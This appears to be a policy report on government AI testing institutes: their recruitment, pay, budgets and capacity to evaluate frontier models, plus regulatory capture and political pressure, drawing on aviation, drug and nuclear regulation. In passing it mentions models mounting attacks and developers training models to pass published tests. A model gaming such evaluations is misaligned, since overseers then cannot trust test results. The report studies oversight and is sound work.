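Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which protects against favouritism but takes time. AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked for help from the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The law allows exceptions to open competition where the needs of the civil service justify them, and the Commission devised "class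 approvals", which let AISI fill certain kinds of post without one.

In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission also publishes the more senior exceptions. It was satisfied enough to let AISI's department, DSIT, make more exceptions and to offer other organisations the same arrangement. DSIT confirmed in its *Response* to questions about its exceptions that many were for short-term technical staff at AISI.

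These jobs can be short. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom AISI appointed for 24 months, the maximum for a temporary post without open competition. Two years is enough to run many evaluations, but a tester may leave soon after learning to explain the results to ministers. Short terms also bring in people with recent industry experience, though some will hope to return to the companies they have tested.

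The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays researchers more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advert from August 2026, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level, for a total of £145,000. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so it comes to about £21,600 rather than the roughly £42,000 it would be on the full amount.

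AISI's salaries are high for the civil service but well below what leading AI researchers can earn. When AISI advertised its first jobs in 2023, at £85,000 to £135,000, The Stack compared them with an average civil service salary in London of about £39,000. It also cited a 2018 report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. The top of AISI's range has risen by only £10,000 since 2023.

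Many of AISI's technical staff nevertheless took a pay cut to join, according to the Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. AISI offers them early access to models from several companies, which no single developer could do, and lets them research and publish without having to help sell a product. They can also influence the government directly. In July 2026 a minister said AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas.

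Keeping experts may be harder than recruiting them. In July 2026 AISI advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, and described these as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist in June but was described as its "former" chief scientist by late November. AISI had no technical vacancies open at that point, so it may have been more worried about losing experienced staff than about finding applicants. It may also have been waiting for the new funding.

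### Tours of duty

American officials call the same idea a "tour of duty", in which a specialist leaves industry for a few years of public service. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology official, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government needed an organisation that could attract talented people for such tours. He said experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector and that recruiting them would take resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

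CAISI has attracted some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal jobs, places for guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits, so specialists can help without becoming permanent officials.

But an expert might reasonably hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a tour of duty without being sure that the government post will last. CAISI lost staff in 2026 and went months without a permanent leader. The wider government had also been cutting technical expertise, and in March 2025 it closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other federal agencies.

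CAISI's small size also limits what it can tell other officials. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says policymakers rarely get briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts, and that the briefings they do get tend to be general. For example, it says nobody has the resources to determine whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

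The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) proposes preparing to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive for the federal government, and probably impossible under existing pay limits. The most current knowledge is also usually outside government, and officials cannot predict which skills they will need next. The institute still considers permanent staff important. A temporary expert in biological weapons, for example, would need security clearance, a safe place to run tests and someone to explain what the government already knew, all of which would be hard to arrange after a crisis had started.

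The EU's AI Office also combines its own staff with outside help. In May 2024 the European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists, so it is not comparable with AISI's hundred technical staff. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can provide skills that are too specialised or expensive for the office to keep permanently, but its own officials still have to set the questions and notice when the answers are poor.

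### The argument over CAISI's budget

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. In 2024 Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million without success, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Stevens welcomed the award from the Technology Modernization Fund but said AI safety needed consistent funding.

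Obernolte's bill H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

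House rules also made the funding hard to increase. Transformer reports that they kept the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The committee's chairman promised to keep working on the figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger amount. At the July hearing, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte again estimated that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

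AISI's costs give a rough idea of what these sums would buy. It has £66 million and 250 staff, or about $350,000 per person, including computing, grants and offices. At that rate, $20 million would support 57 people and $100 million about 285, though higher American salaries would probably lower both numbers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the $20 million version to let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Even this is uncertain, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

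### How many models a hundred people could test

The work can pile up quickly. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. This list of six omits several smaller or closely related models, as well as those with public weights.

No public body has published enough detail to show how much staff time an evaluation takes, but the cost of audits can serve as a proxy. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one at least $1 million. At AISI, a month of one person's work costs about $29,000. At that rate, a limited audit would take about 10 to 20 person-months and a moderate one at least 34.

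Suppose that a public body has a hundred technical staff and that half of them test new models, while the others do research, build tools and study safeguards. It then has 50 person-months available each month:

| Kind of test | Person-months per model | Models tested in a month | Share of September's six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, at the low estimate | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Limited, at the high estimate | 20 | 2.5 | 42% |
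| Moderate | 34 | 1.5 | 25% |

These rough figures treat the whole cost of an audit as staff time at AISI's average cost, although part of it would go on other things. A moderate audit covers more than one model, so a body that examined two models from the same company would not need twice the time. Testers can also work faster once they have written their tests. But three of the six models came out on the same day, and a body cannot save up unused staff time from a quiet week. Adding the smaller models and the main open-weight ones might double the number to test and halve every share in the table.

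CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, a little over one a month, with far fewer people than AISI. Many of these may have been lighter than even a limited audit. A body with a hundred staff could therefore probably look at every important model, but could examine only one or two a month in depth. AISI's practice of selecting the models likely to be most capable is a sensible response, but it requires guessing a model's abilities before testing it.

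### Whether the state has to keep up

Sceptics doubt that governments can ever compete with AI companies. If governments had to pay each specialist $1 million a year to match industry, a hundred specialists would cost $100 million, the whole budget that Obernolte wants for CAISI. Developers also have much more computing power than governments. Even Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will use up to £200 million in credits for AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

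The usual reply is that a government only has to test models well, which is much cheaper than building them. The developer has already paid to train the model and often runs it on its own computers during the test. AISI's hundred or so technical staff have repeatedly found weaknesses that much larger companies missed. A good tester may also be a security researcher or a biologist who would not have received a million-dollar offer from an AI company.

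AISI could also afford to pay more. If all 100 technical staff earned its top salary, they would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of its regular budget. Doubling their pay would add another £14.5 million a year, which the new £120 million could cover for about eight years. The harder problem in Britain is persuading the rest of government to accept such salaries. CAISI first needs a larger budget.

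However, testing can be expensive. METR's and Redwood's investigators used $400,000 worth of model access at OpenAI, which is equal to 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation. Testers can also run out of computing budget before they find out what an agent can do, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. If the developer pays for the computing, the testers depend on the developer for funding as well as for the model.

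The reply is also weaker for the danger that worries AISI most, that AI companies will automate their own research. To judge how close a company is to doing this, officials need people who understand how that research works, and the newest methods are often secret. Someone who left a developer three years ago may know too little about them. This is a good reason for short terms and regular hiring from industry, even though government loses experience when people leave. Wallich, an AI security specialist giving a personal view in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, thinks government capacity has to grow faster because "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening".

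### Sharing testers between countries

Most countries will never have a hundred people who can test frontier models, so they have good reason to share the work. If AISI and the ten similar bodies elsewhere each tested September's six models, they would carry out 66 evaluations. If two bodies tested each model and shared the results with the rest, 12 evaluations would be enough, and every result would still have an independent check.

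The international network of institutes already helps members agree on methods, and AISI and CAISI have a formal agreement to share research and testing. Countries can most easily pool software, test questions that are not secret, and results for models with public weights. Results for closed models are harder to share, because a developer may give one institute access on condition that it keeps the details confidential. A government may also refuse to share tests that reveal what it knows about weapons.

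Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries would give them access to skills they could not quickly build. But it would not give them access to any model that AISI could not get, and a country that relied on AISI would have to trust Britain's choice of what to test and what to pass on. Each country would still need a few specialists of its own to question the results and work out what they meant for its hospitals or power grid.

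The offer will also take up staff time. 10 Downing Street has also offered AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluations, and expects details of its new standards before the next G20 meeting. The same hundred or so people have to test the next models. Other countries could help by sending specialists to work at AISI for a year or two. This would add to its staff and give those countries trained testers when the specialists went home.

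## How regulators come to depend on industry and what protects them

Governments hire many of their AI testers from the companies those testers will examine, and some testers later go back. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. These ties could lead officials to go easy on former colleagues or future employers. The general problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is called regulatory capture. AI meets the three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

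### Regulation that an industry wants

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, so it can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought established companies would often rather have newcomers kept out than receive cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in any new major carrier since it was created in 1938.

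Voters tolerate rules that favour industry because the losses are spread across millions of consumers, who each lose a little and rarely find out why. The few companies that benefit each gain a lot, so they have good reason to lobby, fund campaigns and, as ProMarket (2021) notes, offer politicians jobs after they leave office.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so if the railways influenced the limits, states where rail freight typically travelled a short way should have been strictest. On average, they were. The length of rail journeys, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This fits the theory,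 but it does not show that any railway asked for a limit.

Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A later ProMarket article lists overclaiming as Stigler's first weakness, and its main example is his line about industries acquiring regulation "as a rule".

### What would prove it

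Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. For example, scholars have treated a much-quoted letter of 1892 as evidence that the railways captured their regulator. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new regulator, because it would come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

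They would require anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss think the airline board probably comes closest to meeting this very high standard, but they have doubts even about that case. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes written into statutes as a measure. That would work for the EU's AI Office, which enforces a law with stated aims, but it is much harder to apply to AISI and CAISI because neither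 has a statute that sets out its purposes.

Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence makes the regulation worse, but the public still gains from having it. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far rarer. If someone proved that AISI had softened a report to please a developer, Britain would have a good reason to reform AISI, but it might still be better off with AISI than without it. Opponents of government testing, however, sometimes treat any sign of industry influence as a reason for the government not to test AI.

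### Influence without bribes

Companies can influence regulators without anyone breaking the law. The simplest way is through money, such as a campaign donation or a fee that keeps an agency running. Career prospects can also influence officials, since an official may avoid offending a company that could one day employ her. A company can also control what officials know by withholding facts or by giving officials more material than they can read.

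In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, law professor James Kwak (2014) describes a less visible channel of industry influence. American bank regulators spent two decades giving banks much of what they wanted, and many of the officials seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the country. Kwak suggests that people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially.

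Kwak supports this with experiments from psychology and economics. Swiss officer trainees, whom the army had assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labelled as "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to a man who worked for the bank's own regulator, mistaking him for a member of the team, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

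These experiments show that such biases exist, but not how much they affect policy. Kwak (2016) fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that the effect is hard to identify, since regulators always have several reasons for a decision. A shared outlook can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. AISI may be more like the EPA, since many of its staff took a pay cut to work on AI safety. But they could still share assumptions with developers that an outsider would question, such as the assumption that somebody will soon build much more powerful systems and the task is to make them safer.

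### How companies influence AI policy

The fullest study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels of influence and asked which currently mattered most.

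In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, companies tell lawmakers that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or promote their own safety policies as the model for a law. Experts identified advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews. Influence over academics, who often need companies' money and computers, came up in ten, and companies' control of information came up in nine. The media and the status of technology executives each came up in seven. Experts disagreed about whether staff moving between government and industry was a serious problem yet.

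Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would seek weak rules or none. Only three discussed Stigler's concern, that companies use rules to hold back competitors. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

Seventeen interviews can show which channels experts noticed, but not how much each channel changed policy. The interviews are nearly three years old and took place before AISI and CAISI had much of a record. Other figures support the concern about advocacy. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry.

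Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading the law. But they say they did not measure how far capture has gone. Some of what they counted, such as alleged breaches of copyright or antitrust law, would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition only if it also changed what regulators did.

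Groups other than companies might also want to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI will threaten the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and others, who could press a central regulator to protect them. It cites this pressure and the risk of capture by developers as reasons not to create such a regulator, whereas Carpenter and Moss's reasoning would support designing one carefully.

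### What a developer could gain from AISI or CAISI

AISI and CAISI cannot license a model or keep a rival out of the market, so the classic reason for capturing a regulator is missing. A developer could still benefit if either body chose easier tests, published less, or advised ministers that the developer's safeguards were good enough. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that competitors have to pay to catch up. Companies could seek the same advantage from the voluntary standards that AISI is now drafting.

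Developers' strongest influence over AISI comes from controlling access to their models. If AISI offended a company, the company could stop sending it models. AISI would then lose test results and find it harder to recruit, because it lists pre-release access to several frontier models among the attractions of working there. There is no public evidence that a developer has ever punished AISI for a finding. But AISI's staff know that it could happen, and an official who worries about this might soften a report without being asked.

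Developers also see AISI's results before the public does, with good reason, since publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it would help criminals. But this gives the company time to argue about the wording, and outsiders cannot see what changed. The companies also know far more about their own models, so they may win arguments about technical details. The former staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. In-house testers reduce the government's disadvantage. The same staffer thought technical expertise in Congress sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely, perhaps because experts spot unworkable rules or because they absorb the industry's view of what is reasonable.

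AISI also works with developers as partners. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, with backing from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, among others. That December it agreed to do joint research with Google DeepMind. Such projects give AISI's researchers access and knowledge that they could not easily get otherwise. They also give AISI a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it has to criticise.

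The wider British government also has commercial reasons to please developers. In February 2025, the department that then housed AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services, while AISI was testing the company's models.

The AI Office can fine companies, so developers have more to gain from regulatory capture in the classic sense. Birhane and colleagues complain that industry helped draft the EU's code of practice, and that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would also require them to show that developers' lobbying caused a good part of the change and that the result was worse for the public. Some of the changes may have made the code more workable.

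AISI has so far published unwelcome findings about several developers' models, so it does not look strongly captured. Weak capture would lead it to skip some tests and leave sentences out of its reports, and the public cannot check for those omissions.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Other industries have decades of experience with these problems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them.

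Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about it. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation uncovered a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

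Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts for it and give them FAA advisers they can talk to directly. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The FAA must also review critical new design features itself before it can delegate work on them. These changes did not solve all of Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and capped production.

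Like Boeing's checkers, a frontier developer's safety staff judge a product that their employer wants to release on time. Late changes to a model can also make earlier tests misleading. But the FAA delegated a power it could take back, and no aircraft could carry passengers without its certificate. British and American testers have no such power, so AI companies that assess themselves have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA could also rely on decades of engineering standards and accident investigations, while AI testers are still working out their methods.

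### Drug companies' fees

In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new medicine, and patients and companies complained. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews and spend the money on more staff. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's programme for human medicines. Every five years, the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and the deadlines it will try to meet, before Congress votes on the result. The usual target is to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six.

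Reviews became much faster, which helped patients waiting for good medicines. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that medicines approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than those approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, the deadlines that came with the fees did more harm than the fees, perhaps because reviewers rushed to finish.

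A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to demand safety studies after approval and allowed it to spend more of the fee money on monitoring. It also required the agency to consult patient and consumer groups before each new agreement and to publish minutes of its negotiations with industry.

The FDA arrangement has two protections that a private AI evaluator lacks. A drug company pays for a review whether or not the FDA approves the medicine, and it cannot take its application to a friendlier American regulator. Carpenter and Moss's book, which examines the FDA among other agencies, found that capture was far from complete. AI testers would face similar deadline pressure, since developers want results within weeks. But a developer can change its model the day after it is approved, whereas an approved medicine stays the same. The FDA can also refuse to consider an application that lacks the necessary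 trials, while AISI has to work with whatever developers give it.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants normally have at least two. The operator must give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. NRC staff may not own shares in specified nuclear companies.

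The system has not always worked. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio might have dangerous cracks in equipment on top of its reactor. They wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. Stationing inspectors at the plant and rotating them did not prevent this, because managers elsewhere made the decision. The NRC later ordered more frequent inspections of this type of reactor, improved its inspectors' training and fined the operator $5.45 million.

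The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised resemble these inspectors. But the NRC's inspectors have a legal right of access, work for the government and can turn to a regulator with the power to shut the plant down. Rotating inspectors among the nuclear industry's more than 50 sites is also easier than rotating evaluators among a handful of frontier AI developers that guard their secrets from one another.

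### Rules on jobs and shares

The three public AI bodies all have rules on conflicts of interest, though for the most part these are general rules for officials:

| Body | While in post | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staff must declare conflicts; the chair had to sell shares in companies that the institute might test | The department sets conditions for each person, usually on confidential information and sometimes on lobbying |
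| CAISI | A criminal law bars federal employees from matters that affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job | They may never represent a company to the government on a specific case they worked on; senior officials also face a one-year limit on contacting their old agency |
| AI Office | Officials may not hold interests that compromise their independence; members of its scientific panel must be independent of AI providers | For two years, staff must report new jobs, and the Commission can restrict or forbid those that conflict with their recent work |

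Britain applied its rule on shares strictly to AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies, and arranged not to profit personally from a fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although officials did not consider it a conflict. The price was based on the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. Anthropic was growing fast, so this probably cost him a lot of money. He remained a partner in an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

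Requiring officials to sell their shares removes a clear conflict of interest and does the public little harm, provided the rule does not deter too many good candidates. For less senior posts, declaring interests may be enough. The Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, for example, had to declare his own interests and those of close family to the department's top official, according to the UK government.

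Britain is less strict about what officials do next. DSIT published the conditions it set for staff who left in 2025. Its head of AI engineering joined Anthropic the day after he left. He had to protect confidential information, but there was no stated ban on lobbying. Its deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic after 18 days. She had to avoid contact with the government for three months and could not lobby for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year. However, the conditions expressly allowed her to work on the memorandum between Anthropic and the government. Neither worked at AISI, and there is no suggestion that either did anything improper. By comparison, a former official who joined the advisory board of UKAI, an AI trade body, got a two-year ban on lobbying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advice Letter Michael Potter Advisory Board Member UKAI* (2026).

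Politicians make such moves too. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI and argues for state testing, took a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) covers his application under the rules for former ministers. The job may not have changed his view of AISI, but readers should know about it when they weigh that view.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of an industry job distorts officials' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by deHaan and colleagues mostly found that the prospect of a private job went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show off their skill. An AI tester hoping to work for a developer could likewise impress it by finding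 a serious flaw in its model, but would have less reason to criticise its management in public.

A long ban on working for developers would remove some of this temptation but would also make recruiting harder. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI has few credible leaders who have no ties to industry and would not take an industry job after government. Many of the best candidates for AISI expect to work for a developer afterwards, and a young researcher might turn down a two-year post followed by a year without work in her field.

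The government could pay departing staff to wait before joining an AI company. If all of AISI's hundred or so technical staff served two-year terms, about 50 would leave each year. Paying each of them AISI's top salary of £145,000 for a year would cost £7.25 million, or 11% of its regular budget. The real cost would be lower, since some would stay longer and many would go to universities or charities. A six-month wait only for people joining a company whose models they had tested would cost much less and deal with the most serious conflicts of interest. Former staff would still know about the government's tests after the wait, so AISI would have to change some of the tests when people left.

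### Taxes or a levy

AISI and CAISI get most of their money from taxpayers, so developers can't threaten their budgets directly. But a budget that depends on politicians can be small, as CAISI's is, and companies can lobby to keep it small. The alternative of a compulsory levy on developers would cost each of them £13.2 million a year if five shared AISI's £66 million equally.

The most important feature of a levy is whether the companies can use it to bargain. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it oversees, but those companies cannot choose another regulator, and Congress sets the total. The US Office of Thrift Supervision had a worse arrangement because it depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and some of them could switch to a different regulator. Kwak writes that it apparently tried to attract fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation. Congress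 abolished it after the financial crisis.

A levy on AI companies to fund testing should be compulsory, its amount should not depend on the test results, and the companies should not negotiate the testers' deadlines. Even then, the government might become reluctant to upset the companies that pay for the testing. It should be similarly careful about accepting free computing power from developers, because a company can withdraw computing power more easily than it can stop paying a tax.

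### Separating the tester from the regulator

Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the first job was undermining the second, so Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now has a similar mix of duties, since it both tests American companies' models and looks after their interests. Separating these jobs would make it easier for CAISI's testers to give companies bad news.

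In Britain, the Commons business committee wants a new regulator to enforce the rules while AISI supplies the evidence. AISI could then keep helping developers fix their models without also deciding whether to punish them, and developers might share more with a body that could not fine them. But this arrangement would cost more, because the regulator would need some technical experts of its own to judge AISI's findings and would have to hire them from the same small pool. It might also lack the detailed knowledge that comes from testing, and so defer to AISI or the company. The NRC's decision on Davis-Besse shows that a separate regulator can still give too much weight to a company's costs.

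### Publication, re-checks and rotation

A duty to publish makes it harder to hide unfavourable findings. AISI could be required to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, three months, and to state whether the developer asked for changes. If it left something out for security reasons, it could say so, as outside investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. It could also publish its agreements with companies. The FDA's minutes are a precedent. In Brussels, the public register of meetings made it possible to calculate industry's 77% share.

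Publication does not force an agency to listen to critics, however. In 2003 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, proposed freeing national banks from many state laws and received more than 2,700 comments. The vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept its central provision. Publishing more about AI tests could also help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them. It could make companies less willing to share information too, in which case AISI might learn less unless it had a legal right to that information.

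Random re-checks would let AISI keep more of its methods secret. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when someone else may repeat their work, although that reform also changed how auditors were chosen and paid. A second government institute could repeat one in ten of AISI's evaluations, chosen at random after AISI had finished its report. The developer would have to keep the tested version available to both institutes. Re-checks would be expensive for the most thorough tests, and two institutes with the same outlook might miss the same problem.

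AISI could also move testers from one developer's models to another's every two or three years. Unlike embedded evaluators, they would stay in the same organisation, so companies would have less reason to worry about secrets. But testers learn a lot from working with the same company's models, and a new team might miss something the old one would have noticed. The NRC's seven-year limit reflects the time it takes to get to know a plant. Shorter periods might be reasonable for AI, because models change so quickly that some of what testers learn would go out of date anyway. Moving half of a team at a time would preserve some of the knowledge that is still useful.

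### More sources and paid critics

Officials who hear only from developers are likely to adopt the developers' view of the problem. A second source helps them notice what the first has left out. AISI, for example, found attacks by GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's more general figures had obscured. A company also gains less by pressuring one tester when there are several. But if the company can choose its testers, they may compete to be lenient, as the thrift regulator seems to have done. A government can reduce this risk by choosing the testers itself, or by requiring the company to give all of them access. Each extra tester needs staff, and developers can reasonably object to running the same tests five times.

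Governments can also pay people to argue for the public. Kwak notes that before the financial crisis, no American bank regulator's main job was to protect consumers, and few people came to Washington to defend consumers against banks. Congress created a consumer protection agency for finance in 2010. Many American states fund an office that represents households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. An equivalent for AI could question AISI's choice of tests, comment on draft standards and speak for people who might be harmed. Wei and colleagues recommend funding such work independently and giving civil society better access to policymaking.

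Critics would need computing power and some confidential information to do more than comment on what companies publish. Public grants of computing power would also help academics who now depend on developers for it and may avoid research that those developers dislike. But a funded critic may exaggerate a danger to justify its budget, or share the outlook of the ministers or donors who pay for it. These risks would be smaller with several critics funded by different sources than with one large official advocate, but the grants might be too small for any of the critics to afford a team good enough to challenge a developer's technical claims.

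## Whether a government's own testers are free of political pressure

Official testers have no model to sell, but they answer to politicians with interests of their own. A president wants his country to lead in AI, and he has friends and enemies among the people who run AI companies. He could press testers to play down a danger in one company's model or to exaggerate a flaw in another's. State testing might therefore only replace commercial bias with political bias. The best evidence comes from CAISI's troubles in 2026.

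### CAISI's year

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, its announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order on AI. In June, according to the same story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented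 the executive order. CAISI kept testing models internally.

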